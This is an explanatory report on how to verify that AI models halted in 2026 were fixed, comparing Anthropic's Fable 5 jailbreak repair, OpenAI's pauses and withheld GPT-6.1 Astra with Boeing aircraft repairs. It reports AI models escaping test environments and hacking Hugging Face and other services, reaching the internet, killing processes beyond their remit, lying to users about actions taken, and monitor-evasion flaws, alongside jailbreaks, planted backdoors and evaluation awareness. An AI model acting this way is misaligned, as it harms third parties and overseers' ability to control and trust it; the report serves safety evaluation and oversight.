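# Whether a patched or retrained AI model can be shown to be free of the failure that halted it

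## What it means to show that a halted model is fixed

A halt is a decision by a government or the developer to take an AI model out of use or stop its training. If the model was halted because of a failure, someone must later decide whether the developer has fixed the failure. This question became practical in June 2026, when US export controls led Anthropic to suspend its new model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls eighteen days later, after the company had changed the safeguards.

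What counts as good evidence that a halted model is fixed depends on what "fixed" means, and the word covers at least five different claims. Some of these claims can be true while others are false, for reasons that depend on how the models work and where a developer can repair them.

### Weights, and why there is no faulty line to delete

A language model takes in text (the prompt) and produces text in reply. What it writes depends on its weights, which are numbers inside the model. A large model has billions of them. The US telecommunications agency NTIA explains in *AI Model Weights* that training on many examples sets these numbers. When the model gets an example wrong, the training program adjusts the weights slightly so that the model does better. Programmers don't write code that tells the model what to do when somebody asks about poisons, for example.

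When a function in ordinary software misbehaves, a programmer can find the lines responsible and change them. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives the example of a food-delivery app, which lets its user leave a tip because a programmer put that function in. Language models, in a phrase Amodei credits to his colleague Chris Olah, are "grown more than they are built". Researchers who looked inside them found that most single units (the "neurons") take part in many unrelated words and concepts. An inspector can examine the part of an aircraft that broke, but a language model may have no such part, or none that anyone can yet find reliably. Amodei has an interest in saying so, since he is arguing for research that his own company pursues, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of over 100 independent experts, also describes the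 inner workings of models as poorly understood.

Checking a repair is even harder because the same prompt can get different answers. The model computes a probability for each possible next word (or piece of a word). The software then picks one using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature zero the software always picks the most likely candidate.

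A model can give different replies to the same question even at temperature zero, the setting expected to make them identical. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines describes asking a large open model one harmless question 1,000 times at that setting and getting 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued one way and eight another. The differences arose because the server handles requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. Batch size changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, which changes how the results are rounded. When the engineers forced the same order every time, all 1,000 replies were identical.

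Variation between runs matters more for refusals than for simple factual questions, such as where a physicist was born. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each under varying settings, and graded every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full one. Depending on the model, the grade changed between runs for 18 to 28 per cent of the requests. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, and part of the variation is noise from the AI system that graded the replies. Still, a single refusal after a repair proves little, even if the tester uses the same prompt that caused the halt.

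### Where a fix can sit

A chatbot or an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) is a product with several layers, and a developer can repair it in any of four places. A patch is a targeted change in any of these places, meant to stop a known failure.

One place for a fix is a filter around the model, usually a safety classifier, which is a smaller, separate AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. A filter doesn't change the model's weights, so the model can still produce everything it could before. Anthropic, for example, released Fable 5 alongside Claude Mythos 5, which runs on the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners. Blocking an output also doesn't remove the model's tendency to produce it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes an experiment with small models working as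 agents. When a model was barred from repeating a failed command word for word, it sometimes issued nearly the same command with the parts reordered or the quotation marks changed.

The developer can also change the model's instructions and settings, which include the system prompt (standing instructions that the software places before every conversation), the temperature and the list of tools the model may use. This also leaves the weights unchanged, along with any filter. Such a change is easy to make and to reverse, and outsiders may not notice either. *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026), a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, warns that a provider can change the weights, system prompt or filter without changing the model's name. A regulator who wants to rely on a test has to know which combination of weights, filter, instructions and settings the testers used.

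Retraining changes the model's weights. It ranges from fine-tuning, which is brief further training on selected examples, to a new full training run. Unlike a filter, retraining can change what the model itself tends to do, but its side effects are hard to bound because the same weights serve many purposes. It also leaves the filter, the instructions and the machines unchanged, so if a badly configured server caused the failure, the retrained model may run under the same conditions again.

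Some failures involve an agent acting on computers it should never have reached. The developer can fix the computers and the network by closing a connection, revoking a password, or moving the agent to an isolated machine. These repairs limit what the model can reach but leave its weights unchanged, so the same failure could happen again if the model ran on another machine with an open connection.

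Developers tend to combine safeguards at several layers, a strategy that the Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls "defence-in-depth". This makes products safer but also makes test results harder to interpret. If a tester enters the prompt that triggered the original failure and the repaired product refuses, the tester cannot tell from the refusal alone which layer produced it or what would happen if that layer failed.

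### Five things that "it is fixed" can mean

Someone who declares a halted model fixed may be making any of these claims:

1. The reported case no longer occurs. The prompt or situation that led to the halt now produces an acceptable result.
2. Close variants do not occur either, such as the same request in other words, in another language or with a spelling mistake.
3. The developer has found the root cause and removed it. The root cause is the condition without which the failure would not have happened.
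4. Nothing else broke. The model still does what it did well before, and the repair has added no new failures.
5. The repair holds, both in use over time and against people who try to undo it.

These claims can't be ranked so that each one implies those below it. Removing the root cause should eliminate the reported case and the variants that share that cause, but it may damage something else. A crude filter may stop every variant anyone can think of without removing the cause.

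A developer can fix the reported case without fixing the failure behind it. Suppose a chatbot tells a user how to make a poisonous gas at home because the user presented the request as a scene in a play, and the government halts the model. The developer adds a filter that looks for conversations like the reported one, sends the original prompt several hundred times, gets a refusal each time and announces that the model is fixed. That is true for the original prompt, the only one the developer tested. Then a tester asks for the scene as a radio script in Portuguese, and the model gives the instructions. It had answered the first user because its training had led it to treat anything inside a story as harmless. The filter doesn't change that, so a user can still get instructions for a different weapon by asking for a story about it. The model now also refuses harmless requests, such as those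 from a teacher who asks which cleaning products she must not store together and a playwright whose scene has no chemistry in it. A month later, someone notices that the filter reads each message separately and gets the instructions for the gas by splitting the request over two messages.

Real experiments show the same gaps. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods of activation steering as repairs for harmful answers that small open models had given. Steering changes a model's internal signals while it runs but leaves its weights alone, so it is somewhere between a setting and a change to the model. For each harmful prompt, the researchers built 19 harmful variants (paraphrases, translations, and changes of punctuation and spelling) and ten harmless prompts that shared either its structure or its alarming words. Before any repair, the four models in the main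 comparison already refused between 18 and 40 per cent of the harmful set. A tester who tried a single rewording might well have seen a refusal and wrongly concluded that the model had been repaired.

The results on the harmless neighbours are more informative. One method raised a Llama model's refusals of the harmful set from 31 to about 82 per cent, but it also raised refusals of the harmless neighbours from 3 to 29 per cent. Testing only with MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, would have missed this damage, because the model's score fell by less than a tenth of a point.

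Some of the clearest evidence on root causes comes from faults that researchers planted on purpose. In *Patcher*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests except when a secret phrase appeared, then tried to repair them. On their Llama model, across five ways of planting the fault, ordinary fine-tuning left the phrase working for 78 to 99 per cent of harmful requests. Gao and colleagues argue that such repairs tend to suppress the reported symptom and miss the mechanism behind it. Their own method starts from a single reported failure, identifies the words in the prompt that the harmful answer depended on, and trains the model to refuse when those words are present. This reduced the rate to 5 per cent or less.

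That is encouraging, but a planted fault has one known cause, which the researchers can check their work against. A failure that arose by itself in training may have several causes, or nothing that could properly be called a cause. A developer who receives one report cannot tell at first which kind of failure it is. Gao and colleagues include that uncertainty in their problem.

The claim that a repair holds can be tested only if its limits are stated. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully proof against people trying to get past its safeguards. NTIA points out that when a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune the safeguards away and share the result, and that some companies let customers fine-tune even models whose weights are private. A developer who claims that a repair holds therefore needs to say for how long, and against people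 with what access and skill.

### Failures that someone provokes and failures that nobody does

In the invented case, an outsider who wanted the recipe used a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests, so it is the most serious kind. To test a repair against jailbreaks, developers and governments rely on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail. Amodei writes that the only way to discover a jailbreak is by trying, and this limits what red-teaming can show. If the testers find nothing, the model may be robust, or the testers may have lacked time, skill or luck. A red team's report is worth little unless it explains who the testers were and what they were allowed to do.

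Now suppose that a parent asks the same chatbot how to get a stain out of a carpet, and it recommends mixing two products that give off the gas. Skilled attackers are of limited help with this failure, which involved no attack, because testers need to know how often it happens when ordinary people ask ordinary questions. To find out, they need large numbers of realistic tasks, long runs in the case of agents, and records from actual use. The rarer the failure, the more trials they need before its absence is evidence that the model is fixed.

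Unprompted failures are also hard to test for because a model may recognise the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, which is known as evaluation awareness. A test of ordinary behaviour is useful only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. Amodei similarly points out that outward behaviour is not reliable evidence that a model isn't deceptive. A clean run of tests is therefore weaker evidence of a fix for a model halted because it misled its operators than for one halted because it recommended the wrong cleaning product.

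The line between provoked and unprompted failures is not always sharp. An attacker can type a secret phrase of the kind Gao and colleagues planted, but so can a user who doesn't know what it does. In most cases, though, it will be clear from the halt which kind of failure occurred. A developer who responds to an unprompted failure with a red-teaming report, or to a jailbreak with statistics from everyday use, has tested for a different kind of failure from the one that halted the model.

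Whoever decides whether to lift a halt should therefore ask which of the five claims each piece of evidence supports, and how strongly. How many of the claims the developer must establish depends on why the model was halted. If the model gave one foolish but mostly harmless answer, it may be enough to show that the reported case and its variants are fixed. If it gave strangers usable help with a weapon, the repair must also hold up against people determined to get around it.

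## The evidence offered when halted models returned in 2026

Export controls halted two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026. Both came back within three weeks, at least for some users. OpenAI stopped work on several of its models that year, then restarted most of it but held one model back. The two companies published very different kinds of evidence for their repairs, and none of it supports all five claims about a fixed model.

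### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with safety classifiers meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. Amazon researchers found a way of prompting it that got past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. After the government learned of Amazon's report, it issued a directive on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

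Anthropic maintains that the failure was minor. It tested other models and found that many weaker ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. These results are relevant to how much harm the failure could have done, but they aren't evidence of a repair, because they would be the same if Anthropic had changed nothing.

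Anthropic also argues that Amazon's technique never reached anything dangerous. The company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a dangerous request has to look very innocent to get through. It calls these requests a safety margin, and it made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It says Amazon's technique got only as far as this margin. That may well be true of the requests Amazon tried, but Anthropic decides where the margin lies, and an outsider can't easily tell whether the same technique would have gone further with more effort.

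The repair was a new safety classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic trained it while working closely with the government, and mentions no change to the model's weights. When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities, so unless it refuses, the user gets much the same help. That doesn't matter if the behaviour was harmless, but the repair for a dangerous failure would also have to cover the model that takes over.

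Anthropic's only published evidence that the new classifier works is that it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The company says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too thin to help an attacker. Anthropic does not say how many trials it ran. Blocking 199 of 200 attempts and blocking 19,900 of 20,000 would both fit its description, but the second would be much stronger evidence. Even if the figure is accurate, someone who can keep trying may eventually get past the classifier.

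It is also unclear what counted as a case. If the testers sent Amazon's own prompts repeatedly, the figure shows that the reported failure has almost stopped. If they used Amazon's method to write new prompts about other software, it is also evidence about close variants. Anthropic describes the classifier as designed to target a behaviour, which suggests that it should catch more than the exact prompts, but the company reports no separate result for variants.

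Anthropic reports that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had an obvious interest in that verdict. The verdict also seems to cover the old safeguards, which Amazon had just got past, so it can't show that the new classifier made much difference. Having tested both versions, CAISI was well placed to measure that difference, and outsiders would learn far more from a numerical comparison than from the phrase "extraordinarily strong".

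Anthropic concedes that the new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how much more often. The company promises to refine the classifier to reduce these errors. However, each refinement changes the classifier behind the 99 per cent figure, and a looser one might let the old technique through again.

Anthropic does not claim that the safeguards will hold against everyone, since it thinks full robustness is probably impossible. When it announced the return, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and expert testers were still looking. The company opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where outsiders can submit new jailbreaks. It also said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. These are sensible ways to find new failures early, but they provide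 little evidence about whether Anthropic had fixed the failure that halted the model.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic doesn't say what standard the government applied. On 26 June, the government had already approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, even though it has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. That approval seems to have depended mostly on who would use the model. A government can therefore let a model return to trusted users with much weaker evidence about the repair than it would need for the general public.

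### How serious a jailbreak is

Part of the difficulty in June was that there was no agreed way to rate the severity of Amazon's finding. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria, in a framework it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. "Capability gain" is how much the jailbreak lets a user do beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, allow. "Breadth" is the number of different offensive tasks the technique works for. "Ease of weaponization" is how little human effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack, so a technique that works on the first attempt scores higher than one that needs skilled prompting and many retries. "Discoverability" is how easily someone could get hold of the technique, so one already circulating online would score high.

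On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low for capability gain, because weaker models could do the same things. Its other scores are harder to guess, since Anthropic doesn't say how much skill or how many attempts the technique took.

The criteria could help a government decide whether a failure justifies a halt and how much evidence to demand before ending one, but they don't measure whether a repair has worked. A jailbreak's score on one criterion, capability gain, falls as rival models catch up, even if the developer repairs nothing. The developer could then truthfully report that the jailbreak had become less severe when its model was just as easy to jailbreak as before. An official who uses the scores should also ask for the block rate.

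### OpenAI's pauses in the summer

OpenAI's halts mostly involved failures that no outsider provoked. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes one. OpenAI had given some employees access to a model trained to work on long tasks, and paused that access after the model failed in ways that existing tests had missed. IT Brief New Zealand reports that in one instance, the model found many stuck processes on a machine and issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop. The command timed out before it ran.

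OpenAI used these failures to build new tests, worked on the model's training and added controls before restoring limited access. Its evidence that the repair held was that, several weeks after the model's return, the company had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. This evidence is modest because it covers only a few weeks of use inside the company that made the repair. OpenAI had also begun adjusting the controls to interrupt the model less often, so those weeks did not test a single fixed set of controls. The new tests are useful because they come from real failures, but like the old tests, they are less likely to catch a kind of failure that nobody at OpenAI has seen yet.

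A much more serious failure came in the same month. OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the models were running without their usual safeguards because OpenAI had expected the environment to contain them. The environment therefore failed to contain the models, and the models also misbehaved by breaking into other companies' systems once they could reach them.

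OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the company's response to the incident. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, and checked each run separately before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grading system scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, while it used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards.

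Most of the changes OpenAI describes were to the environment and monitoring around the models. Engineers more strictly isolated the code that models write, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and arranged the network so that compromising one service would not be enough to reach the internet. OpenAI also extended its automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at or above the level of one called Sol. If the monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

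OpenAI also changed its training methods. It improved the systems that score behaviour so that they would detect and discourage unsafe actions, and it trained models to be more honest about what they had done. These changes could alter the models' tendencies, but the August account gives no test results for any of the repairs, whether to the training or to the environment. It shows that OpenAI had done a lot of work, at considerable cost and delay to its research, but readers can judge whether the work succeeded only from what happened next.

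### The September pause and the return on 1 October

About a month later, another OpenAI research model got limited internet access from an environment that was supposed to have none, and used it to query an outside chatbot. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report that cites OpenAI, dates this to 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates it to 2 September, which is hard to reconcile with a pause that lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October.

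The incident did far less harm than the attack on Hugging Face, but it was close to what the summer repairs were supposed to prevent. OpenAI had said in August only that it had "started implementing" its stronger requirements, so the incident may not have tested the finished repair. Even so, it showed that models could still get out within five weeks of the August account.

The monitoring worked better than the containment, but it was still slow. Citing OpenAI, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later. Staff stopped the work after two and a half hours. If those figures are right, the response took much longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI had set itself in August.

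OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and made two kinds of repair. One was meant to stop a model faster. A central system called the Control Room can now halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order. That doesn't include the time people take to decide, which may have been much of the delay in September. But 日本時事新聞 also reports that the software now stops the work automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, which would remove the human delay in cases like September's.

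The other repair was to remove live internet access from the training environment. After the summer, OpenAI had kept a few connections open for routine services such as logging and authentication. It then had teams of AI agents look for ways out, and Business Standard quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one" of these services. OpenAI patched the flaws and moved frontier training offline. Models that need to practise using the web now work with a stored copy of web pages, which Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes as an "offline world".

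This second repair was therefore mainly to the training environment. If it works, a model has no connection to misuse, whatever it tends to do. OpenAI gives much the same reason in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), saying that it can't yet fully rely on alignment, meaning a model's disposition to act as its developers intend, to prevent harm. The return to training on 1 October is thus no evidence that the model had stopped looking for ways around its restrictions. The protection also ends when a model leaves the environment, because it gets access to the internet and to the company's own systems once OpenAI's employees start using it for ordinary work.

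OpenAI's red-teaming is better evidence about the environment than anything the company published in August. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, dated 23 October, explains that OpenAI used its strongest models as the attackers. That makes sense, because a test with weaker attackers would reveal little about whether the environment could hold a strong model. The agents escaped and reached the internet, as OpenAI acknowledges in a statement carried by The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI then made repairs based on what the agents had found.

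OpenAI claims only that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially" exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. There may still be difficult routes, or easy ones that the monitors would notice. An easy route is tolerable only if somebody stops the model in time, so the containment evidence depends partly on the new shutdown system. The most useful further evidence would come from running a campaign of the same size against the repaired environment and reporting the number of escapes before and after the repair. OpenAI says that it red-teams the system continuously, so later tests could add to or change the October results.

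One of the flaws the agents found was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Its developers had corrected the underlying error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it created a security problem, but they hadn't released a new version, so everyone running the released version still had the flaw. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, mentions this in passing. It matters for any halt because an official needs to know whether people are running the corrected version.

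The same Reuters report covers a separate set of repairs. Earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal system in a pilot. They found several vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood said they had not verified those fixes, so the only published support for them is OpenAI's statement. This caveat does not address how well the offline training environment works.

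OpenAI has promised to keep models in training off the internet until its safeguards improve enough, but Engadget points out that the company didn't describe what those improvements would look like. Without a standard set in advance, it will be hard for anyone else to judge whether a later decision to reconnect the models rests on good evidence.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not return

In late September, OpenAI also cancelled the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes The Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on the reasons. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in that it wasn't always honest with users about which actions it had taken. It was also more inclined to continue a task without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools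 and services even when that might be unsafe.

These failures lie in the model's own tendencies, so OpenAI can't repair them by closing a network connection. A user could run GPT-6.1 Astra on a secure machine and still get a false report of what it had done there. OpenAI withheld the model because it did worse than the old one on the same qualities, not because of a dramatic incident. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described this as part of the normal course of business. Such a comparison is good evidence for withholding a model. It also provides an obvious first test for any repair, which is whether the next version does at least as well as GPT-6 Astra on both qualities.

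Matching GPT-6 Astra would be a low bar if that model was already too deceptive. Models can sometimes recognise tests, so besides the scores, reviewers would need evidence from real work, particularly records that let them compare what the model told people with what it did.

OpenAI hasn't claimed to have fixed GPT-6.1 Astra. It hopes to reuse the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) and train it with further reinforcement learning to make future versions of GPT-6. That plan makes sense if the bad behavior came only from the later training, but if some of it came from the base model, the new versions could inherit it. OpenAI has published no evidence about where the behavior came from. On 18 November, the company still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it was holding back.

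### Safety cases and the decision to continue

The companies' accounts of their repairs are hard to assess partly because they list measures and some results without an argument, so the reader has to work out what these are supposed to prove. Safety cases, which come from industries where failures can kill people, are meant to solve this problem. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

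For Fable 5, a safety case might have begun with the claim that members of the public could no longer use Amazon's technique to get useful help with an attack. It would then have included the number of trials, the way the testers chose their prompts, and a response to the obvious objection that a blocked request goes to another model. A critic could then have challenged a particular step, whereas a statement that the safeguards are strong is much harder to argue with.

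On 28 September, while its most capable models were still paused, OpenAI proposed something like this for training. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration. It doubts that anyone can yet make such a case as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

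Under the guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should avoid rewarding a model in training for cheating on its tasks, which involves cleaning up the training data and adjusting the graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. They should also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds beyond which work must stop. The automated graders shouldn't see the model's written reasoning, because training might then teach the model to write reasoning that scores well, making it less useful to people who check it for signs of trouble.

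For containment, the guidelines recommend repeatedly attacking the environment with checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training and are close in ability to the model the environment has to hold. Developers should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents did. Monitoring should run live, catch as many harmful actions as possible, and be able to pause a run automatically before harm occurs.

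Some items in the guidelines would produce evidence that an outsider could check. Records that nobody can alter would help an investigator reconstruct a failure, and a threshold for test recognition would give a reviewer a number to compare with the results. Other items are good practice, but someone would still have to show that they had worked. For example, a developer can clean its training data thoroughly and still end up with a deceptive model. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so meeting them would not show that the finished model was fit for employees or the public to use.

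OpenAI addressed those later stages in November. It now divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Before employees can use a model outside the isolated environment, OpenAI must test its alignment and how easily monitors can detect misbehaviour. According to 日本時事新聞, some of these tests check for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions, while others replay records of real coding work to measure how the model tends to behave.

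Before a public release, OpenAI runs more evaluations and automated attacks, and it brings in outside testers for its most capable models. It also reviews the alerts that the model set off during internal use. This review helps check a repair because internal use may have exposed a failure that the tests missed. But it depends on the monitoring that produced the alerts, so few alerts may mean that the model behaved well or that the monitoring missed its bad behavior.

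OpenAI decides whether to move a model forward. Under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, senior leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The November account uses looser wording, under which determinations "may be" reviewed with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. Anthropic, by contrast, couldn't bring Fable 5 back until the government agreed. A company that judges its own repair knows more about the model than any government does, but every extra week of delay also hurts the company.

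Outside assessors may reduce that conflict of interest. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its training, safeguards and safety cases. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge in September to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI will provide the model checkpoints, code, training data and monitoring systems that each assessment needs. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

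Apollo's assignment is more precise than most of the evidence published in 2026, because it starts from claims that could turn out to be false. A team of six will spend four months investigating whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. The answer to the third question depends heavily on the fourth, because a record with no attempts proves very little if the monitors can't recognise one.

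## How repairs to grounded aircraft and a radiotherapy machine were verified

Some aircraft repairs are easy to verify. When a bolt is missing, a mechanic can fit a new one and an inspector can see that it is there. A language model may have no faulty part to inspect. But even when a machine could be taken apart, engineers have repaired the wrong fault and declared the machine safe, and people have died as a result.

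### A door plug without its bolts

On 5 January 2024, a door plug came off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills a door-sized opening in the fuselage where an airline doesn't need an exit. Everyone on board survived. The next day the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded all 737-9s with door plugs until they were inspected.

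Twelve fittings on the plug sit just inside twelve pads on the frame, so the plug can't move outwards unless it first slides up clear of the pads. Four bolts stop it from sliding up. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, concluded in *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) that all four bolts were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

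Searchers recovered the plug but not the bolts, which could have torn out during the accident. But that would have scarred the metal around the bolt holes, and the investigators found no such scars. They did find the faint outlines of washers, so somebody had once installed the hardware. Streaks of dust and petroleum jelly showed that the plug had gradually moved upwards over earlier flights. A Boeing engineering review also found that either of the two lower bolts alone would have kept the plug from rising.

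The NTSB didn't publish all this until June 2025, but its early findings already pointed to the way the plug was fastened. Inspectors of other 737-9s therefore knew to check whether the bolts were in place, but they couldn't tell from a glance outside. When investigators removed the bolts from the undamaged plug on the other side of the accident aircraft, the gap along its bottom edge grew by only about half an inch before the plug was ready to come free. A pilot wouldn't easily notice that on a routine walk around the aircraft.

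Settling the inspection procedure took longer than inspecting an aircraft. In *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024), the FAA estimated that each aircraft would need no more than eight hours of work. On 12 January, the FAA (2024) asked Boeing for more data before it would approve the proposed instructions. It approved the final procedure on 24 January, after reviewing the results of 40 inspections (FAA, 2024). Mechanics had to check the bolts, guide tracks and fittings, examine dozens of related components, retighten fasteners and correct any damage. Airlines that had already used an earlier version had to do extra checks, according to the FAA's letter to Boeing, *Approval of a Method of Compliance (MOC) to Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2024-02-51* (2024). Under the same letter, the work was successful only if the plug matched its approved design.

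The inspection results were about as conclusive as evidence of a repair can be. The directive affected 171 aircraft, and by mid-February mechanics had inspected all but two. One was the accident aircraft, which still needed a new plug, and the other belonged to an operator that no one could contact because of sanctions. The NTSB reports that on every inspected aircraft the plugs were properly engaged and all four bolts were in place.

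That seems to conflict with the early news. Australian Aviation's *FAA lifts MAX 9 ban but puts Boeing on notice* (2024) reported that Alaska and United had found loose bolts on other aircraft, and that people thought these were the root cause. Both accounts can be true, since a bolt can be in its hole and still be loose. But the suspected cause was wrong, and anyone who accepted it would have investigated how tightly the factory fastened its bolts instead of why nobody had put the bolts back.

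Inspectors couldn't answer that second question by examining the aircraft. Boeing staff had opened the plug in the factory to reach some faulty rivets, and somebody then closed it without the bolts. Boeing required workers to record the removal of any part so that someone would check that it went back properly. Nobody made a record, and none of the workers interviewed said they knew who had opened the plug. The instructions for these records ran to more than 50 pages and had caused compliance problems for at least ten years. Boeing had made corrections that the FAA accepted, but they didn't work.

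The inspections verified the repair of all or nearly all of the 171 aircraft, but not that the factory would stop making the same mistake. Boeing has since revised the instructions, and new workers on its door team now perform each task under supervision ten times. Those measures may help, but nobody can check them by inspecting a door plug. In *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*, the NTSB recommended that Boeing change its safety process to identify the root causes of such problems and evaluate whether its corrections work.

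Boeing has also worked with Spirit AeroSystems, which makes the plug, on a better design. Extra devices would hold the plug in place even if a worker forgot all four bolts, and the cabin wall panel wouldn't fit unless those devices were engaged. Each bolt would hang from a cord when removed, so a missing bolt would be easy to see. In May 2025 the companies were still working towards certification and expected to fit the new design to new aircraft in 2026. Unlike replacing a bolt, this repair would make the next failure easier to catch, whoever causes it.

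### The 787 batteries, which returned before anyone knew the cause

On 7 January 2013, a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines Boeing 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later another 787 made an emergency landing in Japan after a battery of the same model failed in flight. The FAA then required operators to show that the batteries were safe before flying again, according to International Airport Review's *FAA statement* (2013). By late April it had approved a repair, though it acknowledged that neither the American nor the Japanese investigators had determined the cause of the failures (FAA, 2013).

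Each battery had eight cells. If a short circuit heats one cell enough, the reactions inside it give off more heat, which can start the same reactions in the next cell. Engineers call this uncontrolled heating thermal runaway. In Boston it spread from one cell to the other seven.

Boeing and the FAA reviewed every potential cause they could identify, then designed three layers of protection. To make a cell less likely to fail, Boeing insulated each one electrically, improved drainage, narrowed the battery's operating voltage range and tightened factory tests. It added more insulation between the cells to stop a failure from spreading. If a failure spread anyway, a sealed steel enclosure around the battery would hold the heat and gases until a metal disc burst and vented them from the aircraft through a titanium duct.

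The last layer is containment, which engineers can test without knowing why a cell fails. They can make a cell fail on purpose and check what escapes the box, because the box works the same way whether the short circuit began with a scrap of metal or a wrinkle in the cell's windings. The NTSB's investigation included tests that forced short circuits by driving nails into batteries of the same model. Those tests helped to explain the failure, but the case for the repair depended on testing the new design.

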